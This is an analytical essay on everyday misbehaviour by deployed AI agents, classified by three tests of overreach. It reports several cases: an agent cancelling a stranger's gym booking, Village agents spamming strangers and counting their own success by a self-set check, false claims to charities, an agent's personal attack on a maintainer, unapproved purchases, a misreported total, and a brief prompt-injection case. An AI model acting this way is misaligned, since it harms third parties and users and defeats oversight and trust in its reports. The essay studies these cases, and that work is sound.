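# Ordinary misbehaviour by deployed AI agents: unsolicited messages, unapproved payments and disregard of robots.txt

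## Deployed agents and what counts as exceeding an instruction

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides which tools to call and acts on the results. People now use agents to answer email, keep calendars and book tables. Some agents have sent messages nobody asked for, spent money nobody approved, and fetched web pages despite a robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away. One explanation is that developers built their safeguards for conversation, and that these fail once a model can act. Testing that explanation requires some agreement on which conduct it should explain, because "misbehaviour" covers several quite different things.

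### From a reply to an action

A chatbot responds when someone enters a prompt. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an agent as able to operate remotely, often without supervision, with resources such as internet access and the user's personal information. Both may run on the same model, which only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into actions by giving the model tools, memory, credentials and a loop in which to act. A well-known harness is OpenClaw, an open-source program that many people run on their own computers. *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) quotes Karpathy, an AI researcher, who described OpenClaw and its imitators as a new layer on top of earlier agents, one that takes scheduling, tool calls and "a kind of persistence" further.

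Suppose a user types, "Book a table for four near the office on Friday evening." The harness passes this sentence to the model, along with a list of the available tools and any information it has stored about the user. The model writes a short plan (check the calendar, find restaurants, book one) and then issues a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness carries out. This first call names the calendar tool and Friday's date. The harness runs the query and adds the result, that the user is free from seven, to the text the model reads next. The model then calls a search tool to find restaurants, picks one with a free table, and calls the browser tool to fill in the booking form. The restaurant's site requires a login and a card number to hold the table. The harness has both because the user saved them there weeks ago, so the booking goes through. The harness returns the confirmation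 page to the model. With the task done, the loop ends with a message to the user.

A chatbot would have answered the same sentence with a list of restaurants, and the user would have skipped any poor choices. In the agent's loop, the harness acts on the intermediate text before anyone reads it, unless the designer has added a confirmation step, where the agent must stop until a person approves a specific action. Choosing which actions should require approval is difficult. Approving every call could take the user as much work as booking the table, while requiring approval only for payments would let this booking through, because the restaurant only held the card.

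Stored credentials nearly always allow more than the task needs. A login that can make a reservation can usually cancel one, and a mail account that the agent may read is often one from which it can send. What an agent can do is therefore a poor guide to what the user handed over. A better guide is the delegated scope, meaning what the user understood they had handed over to the agent for the current task. This scope is wider than the literal instruction, since anyone who asks for a table expects the agent to give the restaurant a name and telephone number, but much narrower than what the login allows.

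### Three separate tests

People tend to conflate three questions: whether the agent did more than the user asked, whether it broke an explicit instruction, and whether it broke a third party's rule or convention. The restaurant errand shows why each needs a separate answer.

An agent asked to book a table might also email an invitation to three colleagues whose names it found in the calendar. If the user said nothing about invitations, and neither the restaurant nor the colleagues have a rule about them, the only complaint is that the agent did more than the user asked. This test compares what the agent did with the scope the user delegated, and it is the hardest to apply because users seldom spell out what they take for granted. An agent can exceed that scope whether or not any harm follows. *Agents Unleashed*, an article on the early enthusiasm for OpenClaw, described a user who directed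 his agent to build subagents and, within a week, woke to a phone call from it. By his account, the agent had registered a number, connected itself to a voice service and waited until morning to call. If his account is accurate, the agent went well beyond the request without hurting anybody.

Suppose the user also says "nothing before seven", but every table from seven onwards is taken and the agent books one for half past six. The agent has booked only the one table requested, and no outsider has cause to complain, but it has still broken an explicit instruction. A record of the conversation will usually settle this, so the second test is the easiest to check. The test also covers orders given midway through a task, including an order to stop.

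The third test can come out positive even when the user is entirely satisfied. Suppose the restaurant allows one reservation per guest, and the user asks for two under different names so that the party can choose on the day. If the agent makes both, it does exactly what the user asked but breaks the restaurant's rule, which the user has no authority to waive. Such rules vary widely in force. Some are law or terms of service, others are house rules or ordinary conventions such as waiting one's turn, and the standing of a request in robots.txt is disputed.

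Improving an agent's performance on one test can worsen its performance on another. Maarten Sap, who works on language technologies at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that developers train the models behind agents to follow users' instructions, but that those instructions can conflict with other expectations, such as staying truthful or not breaking into systems. An agent that always did exactly what its user said would pass the first two tests but could repeatedly fail the third.

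### What makes misbehaviour ordinary

Ordinary misbehaviour here means conduct that meets at least one of the three tests during an everyday task, in a product that people are using, with no attacker or malicious user involved.

When an attacker is involved, the most likely explanation is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Krebs on Security (2026) described a January case involving Cline, an AI coding assistant. An attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note on performance but contained an instruction to install a particular package. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got the malicious package into an official update. The developers who used Cline had never asked for the resulting installation, so it would meet the first test. But it happened because an outsider wanted it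 to, and the remedy is to keep outsiders' text from working as a command.

In deliberate misuse, the bad intention is the user's. An agent that cancels a rival's reservations because its user told it to has followed its instructions, and the user is at fault, whatever one thinks of the model's compliance. Factual error is also different from exceeding an instruction. A chatbot that gives the wrong closing time has made a false statement, which the reader can still check. An agent that confuses two restaurants of the same name and books the wrong one has done the job badly but has not exceeded its instructions.

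Scheming, the covert pursuit of goals other than the user's, causes the most alarm, but ordinary cases of misbehaviour give little direct evidence of it. In many of these cases, the agent is working on the goal it was given, but in a way the user would have refused, and it says so in its next message. Such openness does not rule out a hidden aim, but it removes the main reason to suspect one.

Only products in use count, which excludes the break-outs of 2026, in which models under laboratory test reached real systems. Tuquero reported, for instance, that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July were working on a security test with some of their safeguards turned down. Those agents had been assigned to hack, unlike an agent asked to book a table for Friday.

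### The Melbourne gym booking

One case meets all of these conditions but is still hard to classify. On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system while carrying out a task. Its user, Andrew Bird, ran OpenClaw on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Men's Fitness identified him as head of AI at the technology company Affinda. According to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian summary of the BBC's coverage, the gym episode took place in April, and Bird had previously used the agent for email, his calendar and restaurant reservations.

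The classes Bird wanted filled up quickly, so he asked the agent to book them. It said it had found a way to reserve places far outside the gym's normal booking window, though reports differ on whether this was by weeks or months. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked about moving up. The agent replied that it had tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place and that this had worked: "you've moved from #4 to #3 already." He told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not, and the displaced member would have had to rejoin at the back of the list.

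Almost all of this account comes from one witness, Bird. In his earlier post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations but did not mention that it had cancelled one. He has since deleted the post without explaining why, as A1.ro noted. The software company told ABC News that it did not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond. No one has identified the member who lost the place. Bird's employer sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age, which reproduced some of his exchange with the agent from the ABC report, noted considerable public scepticism for that reason. The ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, summarised the ABC report in a notice on 11 August but did not claim to have investigated the case itself. The case is useful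 for testing definitions, but it is very weak evidence of how often agents do such things.

Whether the agent exceeded Bird's instruction depends largely on what he typed, and the accounts differ. In the passage of the ABC story reproduced in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), he asked "if it was possible" to move him to the top of the list, which was a request for information, not action. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up.

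If Bird's request was a question, it authorised the agent to find the answer. The blog Status-Q (2026) noted in the agent's favour that it could be sure the cancellation would work only by trying it. On this view, the agent removed the stranger to give Bird an accurate answer. That seems too generous to me, even if accuracy were all that mattered, because an answer can be honest without being certain. The agent could have replied that the only way it had found was to cancel another member's reservation, that it had not tried this, and that Bird should decide.

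It may be fairer to read the words as a request. People often say "can you" when they mean "please", and Bird had been using the agent to carry out tasks. A commenter under Schneier's post asked why a man who had asked to move up the list should be alarmed at having moved up it. The objection has some merit, since nobody gets from fourth place to first unless three people leave or fall behind. But people also drop out of waiting lists on their own, and an assistant could watch for that, write to the gym, or look for a free place in another session. Bird could have done any of these things himself. He had no right to cancel a stranger's reservation, so he could not give the agent that right. Even on the broadest sensible reading, his words authorised only enquiries and changes to his own bookings. The ASD took a similar view, writing that the agent achieved the task "in an unintended way that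 the user didn't explicitly approve".

The cancellation meets the first test on either version of the wording, but not the second. No published account has Bird telling the agent to leave other members alone, and a lack of approval is not a prohibition. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* raised the question of whether he was supposed to have asked for a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list", which is roughly the instruction the second test would have required. His order to undo the cancellation does not change the result, because the agent had no means of carrying it out.

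The cancellation also meets the third test, because cancelling another member's place breaks the convention that any waiting list depends on. The software allowed the cancellation, but that did not give anyone permission to make it. It is less clear whether the early bookings meet the test. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reported that the agent had secured places beyond the limit shown to members on the gym's website, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reported only that it had offered Bird the option. If the agent made the bookings, it broke the gym's rule. If Bird had ordered the stranger's removal, the case would have met the third test but not the first, and would have been deliberate misuse. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*,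 an incident-monitor entry with AI-generated text, refers to misuse, but that does not fit Bird's attempt to have the cancellation reversed.

None of this establishes whether anyone committed an offence. The three Australian offences that IBTimes UK considered all require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised, and no one has reported any charges. The ASD classed the behaviour as specification gaming, its term for a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention.

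People who agree that the agent went too far still disagree about which part of it was at fault. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that OpenClaw gives a model tools and multi-step planning "without strong guardrails", which puts the weakness largely in the harness. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told the same publication that this could happen with any harness, and that the latest models from leading laboratories would usually reject such behaviour. He has an obvious interest in that answer, but experiments can test it.

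Bird later had the agent write to the software provider about the weakness it had found. According to Men's Fitness, he approved the message before the agent sent it. No published account mentions a similar approval before the cancellation.

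## Emails, messages and posts that nobody asked for

Bird approved his agent's email to the software provider, but most of the messages below went out without such approval. People have complained both that users never authorised these messages and that recipients did not want them, and the word "unsolicited" blurs the two complaints. Whether the first is justified depends on what the user delegated to the agent. Only the recipient, who may never have heard of the user, can settle the second. Either complaint can apply without the other, as when a recipient does not want an email that the user would have approved.

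### The AI Village's thank-you notes

The fullest record comes from the AI Village, an experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents computers, a group chat and a goal, and publishes what they do. It began in April 2025 with four agents, and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* later counted 27. Each agent has a Google Workspace account with a working email address. The Village is a borderline case of ordinary misbehaviour because it isn't a consumer product, but its agents run on commercial models and send email to real inboxes.

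On 22 December 2025 Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, asked its ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. He asked for kindness towards "a variety of different humans" and said an act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the person appreciated it. He did not mention email in the message, which AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces in full.

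Several of the agents chose to send thank-you notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narrative on the same page, and the organisers warn that it may contain inaccuracies. According to that narrative, Claude Opus 4.5 sent eleven notes on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent twenty-four, and the running count reached 157 acts by Christmas Day. It mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada, so by Binksmith's condition the count should have been near one. The agents instead used a test they could pass on their own, which they called "Law M". It consisted mainly of checking that Gmail had displayed its "Message sent" notice and that the Sent folder had grown by one.

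Opus 4.5 sent one note to Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language and of UTF-8, the usual way of encoding text on the web. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the sequence from the data behind the Village's replay page. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, the agent reported that it had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This reveals an email address that the normal page hides. The agent entered the address, the subject line and six paragraphs of praise in three successive sessions. At 18:43 it reported that the email had been sent and that the number of emails in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. It listed Pike as the day's third completed act, after the language designer Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python.

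Pike responded with a furious public post, while others wrote back to the agents. Dan Abramov, a software developer, told Opus to inform the whole Village that spamming people was not a kindness, and van Rossum replied only "Stop." The narrative dates both complaints to 18:10 on Christmas Day. That looks wrong, because the log Willison recovered shows the note to van Rossum going out about eighteen minutes later. The complaints more likely surfaced on the 26th, since the agent's comment on them refers to a policy that Binksmith introduced that day.

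Binksmith told the agents, in their prompt and in a message, not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They stopped, and began preparing contributions to other people's GitHub projects instead. Thirty-seven minutes later, according to AI Digest, he also ruled out GitHub comments and pull requests (proposed changes to someone else's code). The agents stopped again and spent the day writing guidance on consent and building a web form for people to request help. Willison at first thought a prompt was a poor remedy because the organisers could have disabled the accounts. He then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could sign up for webmail elsewhere, so it would still need to be told not to send such emails.

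The organisers had, in any ordinary sense, authorised the notes, although nobody told the agents to email Pike. Sage had supplied the accounts so that agents could deal with the outside world, the goal required contact with many people, and the organisers had already seen what such goals produced. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how, over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote a benefits-screening tool and a puzzle game. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. In his reply to Willison, Binksmith conceded that he should probably have changed the prompt at that stage. An employer who knows that staff are writing to strangers and lets them carry on has authorised it, so the complaint about the Pike email is almost entirely Pike's rather than the organisers'.

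### Messages in the user's name

In late January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 each morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. Bloomberg first reported the story in *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The Star's reprint, *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), includes a reply from OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, who said the tool was "simply not done yet" and was meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks.

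Boyd had not authorised the flood of messages, and he was one of the people it annoyed. But the case is weak evidence about language models, because it rests on his word and the story includes neither the text of the messages nor a cause. Messages from a model that kept choosing to write would have looked much the same on Boyd's phone as messages from a harness stuck in a loop. He called the software "half-baked" and glued together haphazardly, which suggests the harness was at fault, but he also said he had come to see it as dangerous rather than buggy.

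In August 2026, an AI assistant called Instinct sent one email from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account without checking with her. Stanton, who founded the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was trying the invitation-only assistant, made by the San Francisco start-up Spear Street Technology. She called this "a little naughty" in a post quoted by the privacy-compliance site Captain Compliance. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) describes the email as innocuous and dates the incident to 21 August. Stanton said it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email.

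That entry is based on one TechCrunch article, which relied on Stanton's own account. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), another machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to several emails, although Stanton's case involved only one. No published account identifies the recipient or reports an objection. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*, Stanton had expected Instinct to check with her before sending the email. Spear Street later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

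A more dramatic claim has too little evidence behind it to classify. In September 2026 a Reddit user alleged that ChatGPT had searched a linked Gmail account for FBI contacts and emailed them. Hindustan Times reported the allegation in *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* but could not verify it, and the original post has disappeared. Surviving screenshots appear to show ChatGPT admitting that it had "crossed a serious line". Even if the screenshots are genuine, the admission is weak evidence, because chatbots readily apologise for things they have not done.

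### A letter to a philosopher

In late February 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The writer claimed to be Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent with memory that lasted between sessions, and related one of Shevlin's recent papers to its own situation. At first the email itself was the only evidence for what the writer claimed to be, as flyingpenguin's *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell's Teapot to His Inbox* pointed out with some scorn.

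About a month later Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, said he had built the agent. He told Fast Company (*What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*) that he had written it in 306 lines of code, given it web access, persistent memory and a limited credit balance, and left it to decide "what it wants to do". He said it read philosophy papers and then emailed Shevlin, as well as one researcher at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. Yue's account is also unverified, but it is specific and fits what Shevlin received.

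Yue had not chosen the recipients or seen the need to. But an instruction to decide for itself is about as much freedom as a user can give an agent, and a polite email to an academic about his published work falls well within it. Shevlin thought the email sophisticated enough to deserve an answer, but the agent could not read his reply, perhaps because of an error. The other two did not reply, perhaps because they resented the email or because they ignored it, as any researcher ignores dozens of others.

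### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and attacked him in a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy. The agent later published an apology.

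The agent's operator came forward anonymously within days. Shambaugh reproduced the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts on The Shamblog. The agent was an OpenClaw instance that switched between models from several providers. Its main assignment was to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source projects and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to blog often about its work, so that he could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, he told it to act more professionally and left it running for six days.

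His wording on the central point is garbled. He wrote that he did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and did not review the post, but between these two denials he wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". He probably left out a "not", and The Decoder took him to mean that he had neither commissioned nor read the post.

He also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's character and that the model reads at the start of each session. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right, to call things out and to champion free speech. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it instructed the agent not to be an asshole and not to leak private material, and added that "everything else is fair game." The agent was free to edit the file, and the operator could not say when some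 of the more combative lines had been added.

If all this is true, the operator had authorised a blog, a belligerent manner and replies without consultation, but not an attack on a named person. The post arguably also breached an explicit instruction, the file's one real rule. But the rest of the file encouraged belligerence, and a person given the same page of instructions might well have thought a counter-attack was in order. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. His reasons for favouring the first include an unbroken 59-hour run of activity, and research and writing too fast for a person. These are good reasons, but they are stronger evidence that a model wrote the post than that nobody asked it to. The operator could have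 sent a message at any time in those 59 hours, and Shambaugh had no logs to check for one.

The other question, whether the recipient wanted it, is hard to apply to a public post, because Shambaugh was the post's subject and its recipients were whoever came across it. Being unwelcome also can't be the whole complaint, since book reviewers and reporters often publish things their subjects don't welcome. This post differed because it contained, in Shambaugh's words, "obvious factual hallucinations", answered a routine editorial decision with a personal attack, and didn't carry the name of anyone responsible for it. A human critic risks their reputation and perhaps a defamation suit, but the operator risked neither while he stayed anonymous. Shambaugh also couldn't delete the post as he could an email, and a future employer might find it.

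The table classifies each case on both questions. The entry for the Shambaugh post is based on the assumptions that the operator told the truth and that Shambaugh is the person whose wishes matter.

| | The person at the other end welcomed it, or did not object | The person at the other end objected |
|---|---|---|
| **The user authorised it, at least in general terms** | Boyd's morning news digest; the email to Shevlin; the Village's note to the chair-caning business | The Village's notes to Pike, Abramov and van Rossum |
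| **The user did not authorise it** | The email from Stanton's account (recipient's view unknown) | Boyd's 500 iMessages; the post about Shambaugh |

Three of these agents, the Village's, Yue's and MJ Rathbun, belonged to people who wanted to see what an agent would do with a lot of freedom. Only Boyd and Stanton used an assistant as a typical customer would, and their cases are the least documented.

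### How an agent comes to write to strangers

Each of the three experiments began with a goal that named no recipient: do acts of kindness, decide what you want to do, fix bugs and blog about it. To make progress, the model had to choose a recipient, so it looked for people online. The harness gave it a channel that was already open and logged in. Blocking email alone would not prevent such messages, because an agent can also send them through almost any web form. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip through an online police form. Anthropic was testing the model at the time, so the incident falls outside the definition of ordinary misbehaviour, but a deployed agent with a browser could reach the same form.

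When an agent decides whether to send a message, it lacks most of what holds a person back. Someone who writes 157 thank-you letters loses several evenings and starts to feel foolish. Each further note took the Village's agents almost no effort, and their goal rewarded quantity. Yue's agent, by contrast, had limited credit. Yue thought the agent had rightly concluded from this that each session had to be meaningful, and it wrote to three people. The two set-ups differed in too many other ways for this to count as an experiment, but it is what one would expect if limited resources lead agents to send fewer messages.

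In all three cases, the agent could send messages without confirmation, and nobody checked who would receive them. MJ Rathbun's operator had told his agent not to consult him. Only the recipients could correct the agents, after the messages had been sent, and most people do not answer unwanted mail. According to AI Digest, the Village's agents interpreted the silence optimistically until complaints arrived. By contrast, the OpenClaw agent that deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, harmed the person who had chosen to run it.

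Boyd's and Stanton's cases share the open channel and the missing approval, but nothing published shows that either had set an open-ended goal.

In most of these cases, a safeguard built for conversation would have had little to catch. A chatbot should draft a warm letter to Rob Pike for anyone who asks. The text of the letter he received was harmless, and the objection was that the agent sent it unasked, to an address it had found in a code archive. Only the Shambaugh post contained words that a chat safeguard might have stopped, and Shambaugh found no sign of the tricks people usually need to get around such safeguards. The Village episode also suggests that its agents lacked a rule. They followed a plain instruction as soon as they got one, but so literally that they immediately turned to the next group of strangers they could reach.

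### Whether spam law applies, and to whom

Pike and Abramov complained about spam in the everyday sense, which is broader than the legal sense. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 governs email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. It sets no minimum volume, so it covers even a single sales email that an agent has tailored to its recipient. Its main requirements don't apply to a thank-you note from a non-profit's experiment, a letter to a philosopher or an angry blog post, because none of these has a commercial purpose. The Village's agents have also run merchandise stores, and the Act would probably cover an email promoting one.

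Even then, the Act would let a business send a stranger a first email, as long as the headers and subject line were honest and the message was recognisable as an advertisement, gave a postal address and offered a working way to opt out. Recipients cannot sue under the Act; the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies, state attorneys general and internet access providers enforce it.

European rules are stricter, since they generally require prior consent for marketing emails to individuals, but they too apply only to marketing. The British regulator counts a charity promoting its aims as marketing, so the rules might cover some of the Village's outreach. They would be hard to apply to the note to Pike, where the only promotion was a link under the signature. Australian law covers even a single message and includes instant messages, but again only if they are commercial. The American statute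 on automated calls and texts does not cover Boyd's iMessages either. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited the statute's autodialler provisions to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and an agent working through a contact list does not need one.

GitHub's acceptable use policies fit the Pike case better than any of these statutes. They forbid taking information from the service to send its users unsolicited emails, and Opus 4.5 took Pike's address from GitHub to send him one. The email therefore meets the third test for misbehaviour, a breach of an outsider's rule, even though the organisers had in effect authorised it.

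When CAN-SPAM applies, its duties fall on whoever "initiates" a message, which means anyone who originates or transmits it or who induces another person to do so. An AI agent is not a legal person, so its user cannot induce it in that sense. It is more natural to treat the agent as a mail program and the user as the person who originates the email. This reading fits Sage well enough, because Sage set the goal and owned the accounts.

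It works less well for Stanton, who on that reading originated an email she had never seen. Instinct's terms of service lead to a similar result. They appoint the assistant as the user's agent for agreements and financial transactions and make the user liable for its errors, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *مساعد الذكاء الاصطناعي Instinct يُثير مخاوف أمنية واسعة بشأن الخصوصية والبيانات*, which drew on TechCrunch. But Spear Street had decided that its product could send without asking, and Stanton could hardly have prevented an email she didn't know about. A fairer rule would hold the company that left out the check at least partly responsible.

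Recipients face the same problem when they try to work out whom to complain to. The note to Pike carried the name Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic had sent it, though Anthropic had no part in the experiment. The email from Stanton's account would have looked like her own. Instinct has since acquired its own address, as Chronicle's *Viral AI assistant Instinct now has its own email address* reported. This makes it easier for recipients to see that a machine wrote the message, but they may still not know who is responsible for it.

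### Whether a harmless message is misbehaviour

Some people think the outrage is absurd. In a Hacker News thread under a comment by benatkin, one participant asked whether anyone could seriously describe a thank-you email as affecting a person without consent, and said relatives had sent him more meaningless ones. Binksmith also expected little time to be wasted, and Gizmodo reported that he defended the experiment for what it reveals about how agents pursue open-ended goals. The arithmetic supports them. If each of the 157 acts was a note that took a minute to read and delete, the whole campaign took up less than three hours of strangers' time. The notes disclosed that an AI system had written them, and one recipient was pleased.

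The earlier emails to charities weaken this defence, because they suggest the harmless content was partly luck. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, had declined the agents' benefits tool. AI Village documented that the agents then told other organisations that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Nobody read those emails, or the polite ones to Pike, before they went out.

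Willison thinks a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, so his objection applies even to accurate emails. The best argument for his view is the volume of email that agents could send. Email stays usable partly because writing to someone takes effort, which limits how many people do it. An agent removes that effort for the sender, but each email still takes as much time to read. A few dozen emails do no harm, but people would be overwhelmed if every user's assistant were allowed to send them. After Shevlin posted about his email, more agents wrote to him, and he told Fast Company that he expects everyone to receive sustained, highly personalised correspondence from bots. He thought he might need an agent to filter it.

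Another participant in the Hacker News thread argued that the email was not a thank-you because nobody had decided to thank Pike. This goes a little far, since Binksmith had asked for kindness and presumably meant it. But gratitude is worth receiving mainly because someone felt it and took the trouble to say so, and here no person had even chosen Pike to thank.

None of this bears on Stanton's complaint, which did not concern the recipient. She could no longer predict what would go out under her name, even though this email was innocuous and may have been welcome. A user who discovers one unapproved email, however harmless, has to wonder about the next, which might go to an investor or a former colleague. She can then watch the assistant closely, which defeats much of its purpose, or withdraw its access, as Stanton did.

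## Purchases, commitments and bills that nobody approved

When an agent makes an unwanted payment, someone has to bear the cost, whereas an unwanted email may only embarrass its sender. Who should bear the cost depends first on what the user approved, and people who hand a purchase to an agent rarely approve all of it at once.

### What a user can approve

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a birthday present for a nephew. Approving the goal settles only the result, a present by Saturday. Approving a budget limits what the agent may spend on it, perhaps to $40 including delivery. Approving a basket fixes the items, quantities and seller. Approving the final payment covers one transaction, a payment of a stated total from a particular account to a particular payee.

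None of these approvals implies the next. A user can allow $40 of spending without having chosen a toy, or pick a $35 toy without agreeing to the $12 courier fee added at checkout. Users may also approve a payment without looking at the basket. In November 2026 Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, complained that he had given an agent a photo of his shopping list, checked out the cart it filled, and received 72 eggs. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reproduced their exchange. The agent said it had added four cartons of 18 and could find no note explaining why, and Smith pointed out that eggs were not on his list. He had approved the final payment himself, so a confirmation step at that point worked as intended but did not prevent the unwanted order.

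Users can also leave some of these decisions to the agent. A user who says "Reorder the cat food whenever we run low" lets the agent fill the basket and pay, so an agent that buys the usual brand without asking has done nothing wrong. It would not have permission to do either if the user had only said "Find me some cat food." A payment is therefore unapproved when the user neither agreed to it nor left the decision to the agent.

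Some spending does not follow this sequence. A contract can bind someone long before any money moves, so approval has to come before acceptance, which may be a single sentence in an email. Metered services, which charge by use, have no checkout. Charges build up while the service runs and the customer learns the total afterwards, so a budget is the only approval that can limit them.

### Eggs and a swimsuit

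In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that controlled its own web browser and was available to subscribers paying $200 a month. He gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He also logged it in to his grocery delivery services without considering that they held his credit cards, according to his Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

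Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which required a minimum order of $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator instead switched to the delivery service Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. The total was $31.43, but Operator reported $19.68.

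Fowler had approved a search and, on one site, a trial basket to check a price, but he had not approved a payment on any site. The eggs arrived, and his article mentions no refund. This case has the strongest evidence of any payment case of its kind, because a named journalist reported it first-hand and OpenAI accepted that Operator had made a mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the purchase to 7 February but does not cite a second witness.

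OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for the user's confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase, but Operator placed the order without asking and told Fowler only afterwards. In its statement to The Washington Post, OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was probably not the only lapse. It also promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which "the model should default to asking for user input". That wording suggests that the model itself had to recognise when to stop, in which case the safeguard depended on the same judgement it was meant to check.

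Fowler's evidence does not show that Operator "actively broke out of safety guardrails", as he wrote. It does not show Operator noticing a barrier and finding a way around it, and he would have received the same alert on his phone if Operator had simply failed to ask. Operator was not accepting everything on the screen either, because it declined an Instacart membership before checkout.

Instinct, the assistant that sent an unapproved email from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account, sends users a link to approve anything involving a credit card, according to Annica Benning. Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, uses it to shop, order cars and book flights. She told the Wall Street Journal's Katherine Bindley, in Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, that after returning a swimsuit she asked Instinct to show her some alternatives from the same site. It sent a link for her to approve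 its choice. She never approved it, but received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini.

Benning thinks the purchase bypassed the approval link because it was made with store credit, which the shop had given her as a refund for her first swimsuit, and not with a card. The article, published in October 2026, includes no explanation from Instinct's maker, but her inference fits what she describes. A check that applied only to card payments would not cover store credit or any other form of payment, which would explain why the order went through without her answer even though she was sent the link. The article does not give the price. Benning could not cancel the order and was waiting to see whether she could return it.

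Both purchases went beyond what the user had asked for, but neither Fowler nor Benning had explicitly told the agent not to buy anything. The distinction is narrow in Benning's case, because Instinct had asked a question and then placed the order without waiting for the answer.

### A sponsorship at Davos

The most often cited case of an agent committing its user to a deal is also the hardest to assess. CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here’s What That Means*, which attributes the story to the New York Times, describes a user who asked an agent to help secure a meeting at Davos, the Swiss resort that hosts the World Economic Forum each January. The agent found suitable people, wrote to them, followed up and began negotiating. It then agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship without asking the user.

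CommBox, which sells customer-service software, does not name the user or the other party. It claims in the headline that the agent spent the money, but the text describes only an agreement and does not mention a payment, a cancellation or a refund. The $31,000 is therefore the amount agreed, and may never have been lost. Without a named witness, the story is poor evidence of what agents do, but the situation is realistic enough to be worth analysing.

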